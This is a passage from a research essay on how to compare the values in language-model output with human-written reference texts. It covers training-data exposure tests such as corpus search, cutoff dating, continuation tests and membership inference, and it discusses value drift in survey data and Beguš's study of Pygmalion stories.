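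The result for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is especially concerning for studies that use long prompts. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to retain about 12.5% of the novel when Cooper and colleagues used 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% when they used 800-token prompts. AI Brown's prompts are about 670 tokens long, much closer to 800 than to 50. Most of AI Brown's human texts are surely far less famous than *Beloved*, so the share at risk should be much lower, but a test with short prompts could still miss most of what a model has retained.

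Cooper and colleagues also tested texts that the models could not have seen in full. The Llama models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations from four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of political essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The passages in a text that a model knows from elsewhere may therefore be those with the strongest moral or political content.

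Some evidence on encyclopedia articles comes from OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer has published the training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models reproduced more passages, both exactly and with small differences, and the gap between the two rates grew with model size. A search for exact copies therefore misses more retained text in larger models.

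Even an exact match doesn't prove that the model trained on that text. Researchers took 1,000 sequences that a small OLMo 2 model had completed word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new version of the model on the rest. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the new version still completed a significant share of the sequences. Slightly altered copies that stayed in the data may explain some of these completions, and some of the text may have been easy to predict.

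### What shared wording can say about values

Aerni and colleagues counted matching strings, Ju and colleagues scored readability and sentence structure, and the work on books and Wikipedia measured recall. These studies show that models reproduce some training text, but none measured how far exposure shifts a value score, so they give no figure for correcting a measured gap in values.

The closest measurement of inflated scores comes from exam questions. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the training data for OLMo 2 contain word-for-word copies of 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on those questions than on the rest. The difference was 11.0 points in the humanities but only 0.3 in the social sciences. Other developers' models also did better on the copied questions, so the pattern is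 only a correlation. Those questions may be easier, or common enough online that most models trained on them. Exam questions also differ from editorials in having a correct answer to remember.

Exposure does not always explain a result. Larger language models are often worse than smaller ones at predicting how long people take to read each word, and one suspected reason was that the larger models had memorized the test passages. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) examined how much of those passages appeared in the training data and concluded that leakage was not the cause. Reading times are very different from values, but the example shows why researchers should test whether exposure has an effect before correcting for it.

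If a model's article copies its paired human article almost completely, the two will get nearly the same value score. If it copies only part, the effect on the score depends on which words it copied. Suppose a model's 500-word article about a strike contains five words from a dictionary of moral terms, and four of them are in a 50-word quotation recalled from the human article. The quotation makes up 10% of the text and accounts for 80% of the score. If the model had instead copied 150 words of company history with no moral vocabulary, the overlap would be three times as large but would add nothing to the score.

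Nor does a copied quotation settle which side an article takes, since a supporter and an opponent of Catalan independence could both quote Rajoy.

Low overlap in wording is weak evidence that exposure didn't affect the value scores, because a model can paraphrase an argument it remembers. But a model may also reach the same judgment as a columnist without having trained on the column, because many people hold that judgment. Counting copied strings can't distinguish these cases, because in both the texts share a position and almost no wording.

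## How to find out whether a reference text was in the training data

If comparing the wording of two texts can't settle whether a model trained on one of them, researchers need other evidence. The best evidence is the training data, which few developers publish. When the data isn't published, researchers have to reason from dates or test the model's behaviour.

### Searching open training data

When the training data are public, a researcher can count how often a passage from the reference text occurs in them. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that avoids a full scan by using a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

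Suppose the data consist only of "to be or not to be". Starting at each of the six words gives six entries, in alphabetical order: "be", "be or not to be", "not to be", "or not to be", "to be" and "to be or not to be". Both occurrences of "to be" are next to each other at the end of the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last entries of that block. Doubling the data adds only about one step to the search. On RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Its public web page also covers the Pile, C4 and Dolma. The researcher has to search the collection that the generator trained on, such as the Pile for the Pythia models or Dolma for the first OLMo.

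A related tool, OLMoTrace, starts from the model's output instead. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, and for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens, including the post-training data. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the output that also occur verbatim in the training data, without crossing sentence boundaries.
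2. It keeps the runs made up of the rarest combinations of tokens. The number it keeps is 5% of the output's length, so an answer of 460 tokens keeps 23 runs.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the prompt and the answer.

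OLMoTrace highlights the shared runs in the answer and shows the documents that contain them. If the paired human article is among those documents, the model trained on it and its output shares wording with it. But the article's absence is only weak evidence that the model did not train on it, because the second and third steps discard most matches. A researcher should therefore search for the human text first and use OLMoTrace afterwards. The developers warn that a retrieved document did not necessarily cause the output.

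The search string has to be long enough to be distinctive. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with training data from which they had removed overlapping documents. At a typical point in the human-written documents, the six preceding tokens still occurred together somewhere in the data. Six-token matches are therefore common even when the text is not in the data. A match of 20 words of ordinary prose would usually mean that the data contain the text or a quotation from it, and opening the matching document shows which.

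A single changed character breaks an exact match, and longer strings are more likely to contain one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, which contained more of the renamed variables, its score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another method. Essays with anonymized names pose the same problem, and a practical solution is to search for the text between the names.

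An empty result from an exact search rules out only exact copies of a text, not paraphrases or translations. Searching by meaning would help, but Liu (2025), in the conference talk *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, considers it too expensive for trillions of tokens. Liu, who did not work on either search tool, also describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues fine-tuned a model on scrambled versions of a text. The versions shared no word sequences of the tested length with the original, yet the model could then complete the original word for word. Few real web pages look like those scrambled versions.

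### Comparing publication dates with cutoffs

Checking dates requires only the date when the text became public and the generating model's training cutoff. The model can't have trained on a text that became public after the cutoff, but it may have trained on one that became public earlier.

A text's publication date and a model's stated training cutoff can both be misleading. An essay in a 2025 anthology may have been on its author's blog since 2019, so the relevant date is when any version first appeared. The stated cutoff doesn't show how much of a given source the training data contain, or from which years.

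In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for each source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To estimate it for Wikipedia, they collected a version of each of 5,000 heavily edited articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured the model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability, so the effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

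For models trained on the Pile, this method gave a date of March 2020, which is the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. For RedPajama's own model it gave a date in the middle of 2019, even though the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched those data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in them were versions from before 2023.

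They traced the mismatch to two causes. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 still picks up many pages that haven't changed in years. The software developers use to remove duplicates also misses copies that differ in small ways, such as spacing or citation numbers. The developer of one Falcon model had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still had the closest fit to Wikipedia text from around January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

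An effective cutoff shows what period most of a source's text comes from, so it can't show that a particular text was absent from the training data. RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is in 2019, but the model also trained on articles from 2023. Researchers can safely treat a text as unseen if it was written after the last date on which any training text could have been collected, and post-training may make that date later.

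Cheng and colleagues needed the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which companies seldom provide for closed models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that no one could have answered before the events happened. They had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2, then used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the average grade dropped sharply.

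Some models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The last drop fits the January 2025 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues attribute to Anthropic, and the earlier one suggests that the training data has thinner coverage of the two years before the cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace this test. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than both xAI's stated date and the drop in its scores.

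Post-training can also cause a drop in the grades, since a developer may train a model to decline questions about recent events even when its training data cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost half of the questions from the middle period. The test also covers only widely reported news, with an average of ten outlets per story. A model that knows the news up to a certain month may have trained on few or many of that month's student essays or opinion columns.

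### Asking the model to fill in or continue a passage

A researcher can also test whether a model knows details that only a reader of the text would know. In a name-completion test, the researcher takes a passage from a novel that contains one character's name and no other names, hides the name, and asks the model to supply it. People who tried this in a study by Chang, Cramer and colleagues got none right, because the passages contained too few clues.

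*Remember to Forget* (Zhang, Seminck and Amsili, 2024) ran the test on 571 English and 575 French books, with 100 passages from each. In the earlier study, GPT-4 had got an average of 6.8% of names right on the English books, and ChatGPT 2.5%. The open models scored much lower, with the Mistral models just under 1% and the others at 0.27% or less. Scores were close to zero for most books but far higher for a few, such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Models generally did better on books out of copyright, in both languages. GPT-4 got 24% of names right in English classics from before 1923 and in science fiction and fantasy, but only 2% in English-language novels from outside Britain and the United States.

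Zhang and colleagues also looked at how this knowledge builds up during training. OLMo 7B suits this because its developer published its training data, Dolma, and copies of the model saved during training. They tested 14 of these copies on four novels. For *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, both out of copyright, accuracy rose noticeably near the end of training, when they believe the model reached Dolma's collection of books. For *The Silmarillion*, which is still in copyright, the model got some names right early on and its accuracy changed little afterwards. They suggest that quotations and excerpts across the web account for this. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since they could not tell which part of Dolma each saved copy had reached.

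If they are right, a model can pass a name-completion test without having trained on the full book. It can also pass by guessing. A passage that mentions Muggles is obviously from *Harry Potter*, and the main character was the right answer for 29% of the English passages. ChatGPT's errors on *The Silmarillion* suggest that it guessed this way. It answered "Aragorn" four times, though that was never the right answer, and it never answered "Melkor", which was right eight times.

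The test is of little use for essays and opinion columns, which have no cast of characters. A continuation test suits them better. In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten tokens from a novel and counted how many of the next ten it reproduced. To see how well it could do by chance, they ran the same test on a novelist's unpublished manuscript, machine-translated from Chinese. The score was 0.005 for the manuscript and 0.038 for the lowest-scoring of four published novels. Some of that gap may reflect style, since the manuscript was a machine translation and the novels were English classics. The right control is unpublished text of the same kind as the reference text. Someone studying student essays, for example, could ask a teacher for unpublished ones.

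An exact continuation of a long, unusual passage is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training, though perhaps only in a copy or excerpt. Models can still complete some memorized sequences after researchers delete them from the training data and retrain, as they did with OLMo 2, probably mostly because near-copies remain. In a similar experiment, models could still complete up to 40% of the sequences after Liu and his colleagues deleted exact copies, but only about 1% after they deleted every text that shared even a short run of tokens with the sequence. A failed continuation is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, because models usually can't recite what they trained on.

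### Guessing from the model's probabilities

Membership inference is a family of tests for whether a model trained on a particular text, based on how probable the text is under that model. Training raises the probability of each text in the data, so an unusually high probability suggests exposure. The basic statistic is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token:

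loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is a text of n tokens, and the vertical bar means "given the tokens before it". A low loss suggests exposure, but clichéd writing has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so most tests adjust for how predictable the text is. A common method takes the generator's loss and subtracts the loss of a second model that did not train on the text. Suppose a routine business letter has a loss of 1.8 under the generator and 1.7 under the second model, while an unusual essay has losses of 2.1 and 2.6. The essay shows stronger signs of exposure despite its higher loss, because the generator predicts it much better than the second model does. Another test, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, since a text the model didn't train on is likely to contain a few unusual words that the model gives very low probability.

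Researchers judge these tests by AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on Pythia models. These models were trained on the Pile, which came with a held-out set of similar texts. Almost every AUC was below 0.6, and the exception was for computer code from GitHub.

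They offer two explanations. The models were trained with about one pass over a huge collection, so each text left little trace. Unseen texts also share a lot of wording with seen ones. On average, over 30% of the seven-token sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles occurred somewhere in the training data.

Earlier studies had reported much higher AUCs, above 0.7, but their seen texts came from before the model's cutoff and their unseen texts from after it. When Duan and colleagues likewise replaced their unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 on, the best score for the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80, although the model and the test had not changed. The newer articles contained more unfamiliar names and topics, so the test was partly detecting a text's age.

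In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that never consulted a language model and sorted texts only by superficial features, such as the dates and words in them. On eight published test sets, these classifiers beat the best reported membership tests. One of the sets, WikiMIA, contrasts Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events after 2022. With 5% false alarms allowed, the best reported membership test identified 43% of the seen texts. Checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52%, and a classifier based on word counts identified 95%.

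Narrowing the gap in dates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which was released that month, or a label used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reached the same conclusion from six test sets used across more than ten papers. They recommend testing on texts divided at random into seen and unseen, for example by using the random splits provided with some open models or by inserting random sequences into the training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that a newer version of WikiMIA still splits texts by date, only with later dates, and so probably has the same flaw.

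Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a stronger test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It trains many comparison models to learn what a text's loss looks like when the text is in the training data and when it isn't. The test worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Few researchers comparing values could afford to train the comparison models, and the result would still be too uncertain to show that an individual text was not in the training data.

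Even a good test can miss a text that someone has lightly edited. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in passages from the training data with words of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, the loss test flagged only about 2% of the edited passages. A researcher who has corrected the spelling in a reference corpus should therefore run the test on the original version.

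Testing a whole collection is more promising, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a recent shift in that direction. Suppose training on an essay lowers its loss by 0.02 on average, while the loss varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 0.4. That effect is too small to detect in a single essay. With 5,000 seen and 5,000 unseen essays, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.4 × √(2/5,000) = 0.008, so a difference of 0.02 would be detectable. But a small difference in the dates or topics of the two groups could also produce 0.02, so the groups have to be closely matched.

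### An audit of PERSUADE 2.0

PERSUADE 2.0 is a public collection of about 26,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, written for 15 assignments. It is an attractive reference corpus for studying values because the students take positions on questions such as whether to keep the electoral college and whether to require community service.

The published files don't give the date of each essay, but the contents narrow it down. One assignment, on limiting car use, included a *New York Times* article from June 2013, so those essays can't be older than that. A competition on the data-science site Kaggle released about 15,600 of the essays in December 2021. The organizers held back the remaining 10,000 or so to score entries and released the full collection later. Other people have since reposted the essays, and a 2024 competition on automated grading reused many of them.

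For an open model such as the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the audit starts with a search of the training data. The researcher could draw 200 essays at random and search for three stretches of about 20 words from each. The stretches should not contain quotations from the assignment's source articles, because a match could come from the article itself. They also should not contain placeholders for personal names, because an earlier copy of the essay might contain the real names and so not match. Stretches with spelling mistakes are useful because two people are unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same sentence. The search should include the post-training data, where the essays might appear as grading exercises.

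If the search finds a match, the surrounding document will show whether it is the full essay or an excerpt. If it finds none of the 200 essays, the researcher can be 95% confident that the model trained on exact copies of no more than about 1.5% of the collection. The training data could still contain paraphrases or corrected versions. Membership inference would add little here, because the search gives a more direct answer.

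For a closed model, the researcher has to start with dates. GPT-4's stated cutoff of September 2021 is before the Kaggle release, so its pre-training data probably didn't include the essays unless some had appeared elsewhere. Its post-training came later and could have included them. For GPT-4o, Pęzik and colleagues found a sharp drop in news knowledge at the end of October 2023, when the first 15,600 essays had been public for almost two years. Today's leading models are newer, so dates can't rule out exposure for any of them.

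The next step is a continuation test. The researcher gives the model the first 100 words of each PERSUADE essay, compares the next 50 words it writes with the original, and repeats this with unpublished essays on the same assignments. Both groups will produce some matches, because students reuse the wording of the question and stock phrases. A clearly higher match rate for the PERSUADE essays would suggest that they were in the training data, and so would a single continuation that repeated a student's misspelling or an odd personal anecdote. A name-completion test would be pointless because the essays have no characters and the compilers removed personal names.

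The essays that Kaggle held back might provide a better control than new essays. If the organizers chose them at random, they come from the same years, assignments and kinds of students as the essays released first. For a model whose training data ended between the two releases, the first group could be in the training data and the second absent, without a difference in age that would confound the test. A researcher would need to check that the two groups are alike and that no copies of the held-back essays got out early. Comparing losses would also require a model with public weights, since only continuation rates are available for a closed model.

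A closed model that fails every continuation may still have trained on all 26,000 essays without being able to recite any of them. Its developer could settle the question only by searching the training data. Until then, a study that uses PERSUADE with a recent closed model should say that exposure is possible and its extent unknown.

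## How the age of the human texts changes the value comparison

Even if a recent model never trained on the PERSUADE essays, its output may differ from them because of their age. Students wrote the first 15,600 essays no later than 2021. If American attitudes have changed since then, a model that matches current views exactly will still differ from the essays. The same problem applies to news articles, such as those Trhlik and Stenetorp used.

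To see what age contributes, let M be the average value score of the model's texts and R the average for the reference corpus. Let H be the average for similar texts written by people of the model's own period. Then:

M − R = (M − H) + (H − R)

M − H is the gap between the model and its human contemporaries, which is usually what the researcher wants to measure. H − R is value drift, the change in human writing between the two periods. It doesn't depend on which model the researcher tests, so it is not evidence about any model.

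Suppose the scale runs from −1 (traditional) to +1 (progressive), with R = 0.10, H = 0.30 and M = 0.35. The observed gap (M − R) is 0.25, but 0.20 of that is drift (H − R), and the model is only 0.05 more progressive than people of its own time. The two parts can also cancel out. If M were 0.10, the observed gap would be zero even though the model was 0.20 less progressive than people of its own time. Matching the texts by topic doesn't remove the drift, because every human text in the corpus comes from the older period.

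### How far American attitudes have moved

The General Social Survey (GSS), run by NORC at the University of Chicago, has asked American adults many of the same questions since the 1970s. Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, reports that support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.8% in 1988 to 67.5% in 2022, and estimates the rate of change at 1.67 percentage points a year. The average rate for 504 attitudes up to 2018 was 0.34 points a year, counting moves in either direction. If 30 years separated the reference corpus from the model's period, opinion would shift at these rates by about 50 points on same-sex marriage and about 10 points on a typical question.

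The drift can differ greatly even between closely related questions. The table shows the share of respondents who called each behaviour "always wrong" in two years when someone might plausibly have collected a corpus. The figures come from Smith and Son (2013), *Trends in Public Attitudes about Sexual Morality*.

| Behaviour | 1991 | 2012 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex between two adults of the same sex | 72.6% | 43.4% | −29.2 |
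| Sex before marriage | 27.0% | 21.3% | −5.7 |
| Sex between 14- to 16-year-olds | 66.5% | 66.3% | −0.2 |
| Extramarital sex | 75.5% | 80.8% | +5.3 |

In 1991, Americans condemned same-sex relations and extramarital sex at almost the same rate. A researcher who compared a modern model with essays from that year would find a large drift on the first subject and a small one, in the opposite direction, on the second. The contrast is greater if the later year is 2021 instead of 2012. Raw counts on the General Social Survey's page for its question on same-sex relations, *homosex*, show that "always wrong" fell from 75.5% of those who gave an opinion in 1991 to 26.5% in 2021. Downey finds in *Sexual morality* that disapproval of extramarital sex has barely changed in more than 50 years.

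Attitudes to gender roles fall between these extremes. The General Social Survey asks whether it is better for everyone if the man is "the achiever outside the home" and the woman looks after home and family. Raw counts on the survey's *fefam* page show that 42% of those with an opinion agreed in 1991 and 20% in 2021. The lack of weighting seems to matter little here, since the same counts give 27.5% for 2016, close to the 27% in *Attitudes on Women's Roles in the Home*, a profile from Bowling Green State University.

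An attitude that has been stable for decades can still change. Smith and Son describe disapproval of sex between young teenagers as unchanged from 1986 to 2012. But by the raw counts on the General Social Survey's *teensex* page, the share answering "always wrong" fell from 68% in 2012 to 58% in 2018 and 48% in 2024. A researcher who had checked only the years up to 2012 would have wrongly concluded that the date of the corpus didn't matter for this subject.

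Some of the apparent drift comes from the survey itself. Rosenfeld reports that the GSS accidentally left the word "should" out of its same-sex marriage question from 2006 to 2018, so it asked whether couples "have the right to marry". After the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in 2015, an opponent could have agreed with that as a statement of fact. The survey also moved from mainly in-person interviews to web and telephone during the pandemic, which makes the 2021 figures harder to compare with earlier ones. These problems could account for a few percentage points, but not a rise of more than 50.

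### Survey respondents and authors

People who write articles and essays tend to be better educated than the public sampled in a national survey, and opinions on some subjects differ greatly by education. In 2012, according to Smith and Son, 55.7% of college graduates approved of same-sex marriage, compared with 30.9% of people without a high school degree. If journalists already approved in large numbers in 1991, their articles would show less drift than the survey does. Editors and publishers also filter what gets printed, since a newspaper may avoid a position that many of its readers hold.

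How attitudes change also affects which authors' views change. Downey separates the effect of being born later from the effect of answering the survey in a later year. For most of the questions on sex, birth year explains more of the change, though survey year also contributes substantially for same-sex relations. When attitudes change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, the views of a columnist who has written for 30 years may hardly change. Her columns would then show little drift, while student essays collected over the same years could show a lot.

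Surveys also use different units from value scores. A rise of 29 percentage points in approval doesn't correspond to any particular change on a scale from −1 to +1, and an author can mention same-sex couples without revealing an opinion of them. Researchers can use surveys to identify which subjects are at risk and the probable direction of the drift, but not to calculate how much to subtract from the observed gap.

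### Why a model's period has no single date

The formula treats H as if the model belonged to one period, but the model's training text covers decades. The training cutoff gives only the end of that span. Recent years may be over-represented because people now publish so much online, or under-represented because the web has had less time to discuss and copy recent material. Cheng and colleagues measured effective cutoffs and found that most of the text from a given source can be years older than the stated cutoff suggests.

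The next table shows how much the mix matters. It combines GSS data on support for same-sex marriage with two invented sets of training data, both ending in 2021. The GSS data come from Smith and Son for the first three years and from Rosenfeld for 2021.

| Year of text | Support | Share of older mix | Share of newer mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10.9% | 10% | 5% |
| 2004 | 30.3% | 20% | 10% |
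| 2012 | 48.4% | 40% | 25% |
| 2021 | 64.4% | 30% | 60% |
| Weighted mean year | | 2011 | 2015 |
| Weighted mean support | | 45.8% | 54.3% |

For the older mix, the mean support is 0.10 × 10.9 + 0.20 × 30.3 + 0.40 × 48.4 + 0.30 × 64.4 = 45.8%. If a model with a 2021 cutoff reproduced the balance of opinion in this mix, it would resemble the American public of 2010, when support was 45.9%. With the newer mix and the same cutoff, the model's support would be 8.5 points higher. On extramarital sex, the two mixes would produce nearly the same result, because opinion hardly differed between the years. A model's answers can therefore resemble public opinion from different periods on different subjects.

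The prompt may indicate a period and so shift a generator's output away from the average of its training data. The opening of a Project Gutenberg novel, with its carriages and chaperones, makes the language and attitudes of older fiction more likely in the continuation. A base model given 500 words of such a novel may write largely within the novel's period, which could remove much of the expected temporal mismatch. An instruction-tuned model given only the title "Should women work?" has no such cue and will probably write in its usual modern voice.

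*AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) offers weak evidence that a model can tie opinions to dates. The researchers trained models on GSS answers from 1972 to 2021, with the survey period as an input, and the models did well at filling in answers withheld for particular years. But these models were given the period and trained for this task, whereas an ordinary generator has to infer the period from the prompt.

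One model can therefore require different values of H in different studies, or even for different prompts in the same study. To account for this, researchers can calculate the gap for several plausible periods. If the model is more progressive than people from every one of those periods, uncertainty about its date doesn't affect the direction of the finding.

### Stories about falling in love with an artificial human

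*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared human and model-written stories produced almost four years apart. On June 11, 2019, Beguš asked 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, to continue a story. Half of them received a prompt in which a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In the other half's prompt, a second human falls in love with the creation. The plot is a modern form of the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who fell in love with his statue.

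On March 17, 2023, Beguš gave the same two prompts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at their default settings. Each model wrote 20 stories per prompt, for a total of 80. Both models reportedly had a training cutoff of September 2021.

She concluded that the model-written stories, particularly GPT-4's, were more progressive about gender and sexuality. Same-sex relationships appeared in 7.3% of the human stories and 12.5% of the model-written ones. All ten of those model-written stories were by GPT-4, a quarter of its 40 stories. The creator was a woman in 21 of GPT-4's stories and in about 10% of the human ones. One GPT-4 story also described a polyamorous relationship.

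The models weren't more progressive on every measure. The artificial human was male in 22.5% of the model-written stories and 26.8% of the human ones, so the models kept slightly closer to the traditional plot in that respect. In the model-written stories, Beguš also counted 19 references to the beauty of female artificial humans but only three to the beauty of male ones.

The overall difference in same-sex relationships is also uncertain. With 80 stories in one group and 250 in the other, the standard error of the 5.2-point difference is about 4 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The evidence for a difference between GPT-4 and the human writers is stronger, with a gap of 17.7 points and a standard error of about 7. But that standard error may be too small, because some of the model-written stories were not fully independent. Beguš generated half of the model-written stories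 in a shared browser window, and in one case a character's polyamory carried over into the next story.

### Drift, demographics and the model

Beguš explains that crowdworkers didn't yet have access to language models in 2019, so she could be confident that people had written the stories from that year. She cites 2023 research which found that a third to a half of Mechanical Turk workers were using such models for their tasks. The earlier date made human authorship more certain but left a gap in time between the human and model-written stories, and her paper doesn't consider whether attitudes changed during it.

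American attitudes on these topics changed, but not by much. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose 8 points, from 63% in May 2019 to 71% in May 2023 (Gallup, 2024). Support was 67% in 2018, so measured from that year the rise is 4 points. On the GSS question about same-sex relations, the share of people answering "not wrong at all" rose from 56.6% in 2018 to 61.2% in 2022, by the raw counts. Agreement that men should be the achievers outside the home fell from 25.8% to 24.4%. The models' pre-training data also ended in 2021, so drift had only about two years to affect what they learned from it.

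A rough calculation shows that drift can explain little of the GPT-4 result. If same-sex relationships in stories had become more common in proportion to Gallup's figures, the human rate would have risen from 7.3% to 7.3 × 71/63 = 8.2%. Even if Gallup's full 8-point rise had carried over to the stories, the rate would have been 15.3%, well below GPT-4's 25%. Drift explains even less of the difference in the share of female creators, since attitudes to gender roles barely moved and GPT-4 chose women about five times as often as the human writers did.

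The demographics of the crowdworkers probably narrowed the gap. Their median age was 33, and 73% had at least a college degree. Smith and Son found in 2012 that approval of same-sex marriage was 26.6 points higher among people under 35 than among those 65 and over, and that it also rose with education. A sample more like the American public would probably have written fewer same-sex stories. However, 56% of the workers were men, which slightly widened the gap because men approved less than women did. Beguš found that the author's age, gender and education didn't significantly predict the gender of the artificial human, but she didn't report such a test for same-sex relationships.

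Demographics could still explain the gap if the people who wrote the models' training text were even more progressive than these crowdworkers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed that text, so nobody outside the company can check. Recalling the Pygmalion fiction that Beguš found to be well represented in the models would have made their stories more traditional, because those works usually have a male creator and a female creation, and rarely, if ever, a same-sex couple.

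The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is the best evidence that the cause lies in the model. They reportedly had the same training cutoff and wrote their stories on the same day, so any drift since 2019 applied equally to both. Yet GPT-4 wrote ten same-sex stories and GPT-3.5 wrote none. Only 16 of GPT-3.5's 40 stories could have counted, because the other 24 gave no character a gender. At GPT-4's rate, about four of those 16 would have been same-sex stories.

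Meta's Llama 3 70B, which Beguš added in May 2024, makes it even less likely that the difference in period explains the results. It was a newer model, but only one of its 40 stories at default settings had a same-sex couple, a lower rate than among the 2019 crowdworkers. But like GPT-4, it often chose female creators (65% of stories). If the models had simply absorbed more recent attitudes, there would be no obvious reason for the two measures to diverge.

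Beguš assumes that OpenAI gave GPT-4 additional training to make it more egalitarian. She says in a UC Berkeley article by Pohl that developers' choices can override the values in training data. This explanation is plausible and fits the contrast with GPT-3.5, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two models may also have differed in size and training text.

Part of the difference may come from the procedure. Only the crowdworkers answered a questionnaire after writing, which asked for details about their characters even if the story had left them out. If a worker's story didn't specify the lover's gender, the worker could supply it afterwards, while a similar story by GPT-3.5 stayed ungendered. This makes the comparison with GPT-3.5 less reliable than the one with GPT-4, which usually gave its characters a gender.

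### Errors in both directions

An old reference corpus can make a model look progressive when its output only reflects the more recent texts it was trained on. In the invented example, the model trained on the older mix has a support level of 45.8%. It looks 15.5 points more progressive than people writing in 2004, when support was 30.3%, and 18.6 points more conservative than people writing in 2021. The model's output is the same in both comparisons, and nobody has added a political lean to it.

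A researcher who replaces an old corpus with a very recent one may therefore just exchange one error for the other. The new corpus makes the model look dated if attitudes have kept moving in the same direction since most of the model's training text was written. But American support for same-sex marriage has fallen in recent years. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 65% in May 2026, down from a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023. A model that matched public opinion perfectly in 2022 would look progressive next to essays from 2026.

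The size of this recent drift depends heavily on whose writing the corpus contains. Support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, but stayed at 87% among Democrats. If authors followed their parties, a model with a fixed position would appear to move well to the left relative to conservative writers over those four years, but not relative to liberal ones.

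## How post-training norms differ from the values of any period

A researcher could avoid value drift by comparing a model with human texts from exactly the years its training data represent. The model's texts might still express different values, because the developer trained it further on how an assistant should answer. Let B be the average value score of the base model's texts, before that further training. As before, M is the average for the finished model, H for people of its period and R for the reference corpus. The observed gap then has three parts:

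M − R = (M − B) + (B − H) + (H − R)

M − B is the effect of post-training, B − H is the distance between the base model and its human contemporaries, and H − R is value drift. In the earlier invented example, R = 0.10, H = 0.30 and M = 0.35. If the base model scores 0.28, the observed gap of 0.25 consists of 0.07 from post-training, −0.02 from pre-training and 0.20 from drift. Using a corpus from the model's own period removes the 0.20 from drift but leaves the 0.07 from post-training.

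### What post-training adds to a text

The written rules, raters' choices and example answers used in post-training aren't a sample of public opinion in any year, and other language models often wrote the example answers. For example, a company may train its assistant to stay neutral on abortion because of its view of what an assistant is for. Many people held strong views on abortion in 1995 and many do now, so changing the date of the human corpus wouldn't make it match the assistant's neutrality.

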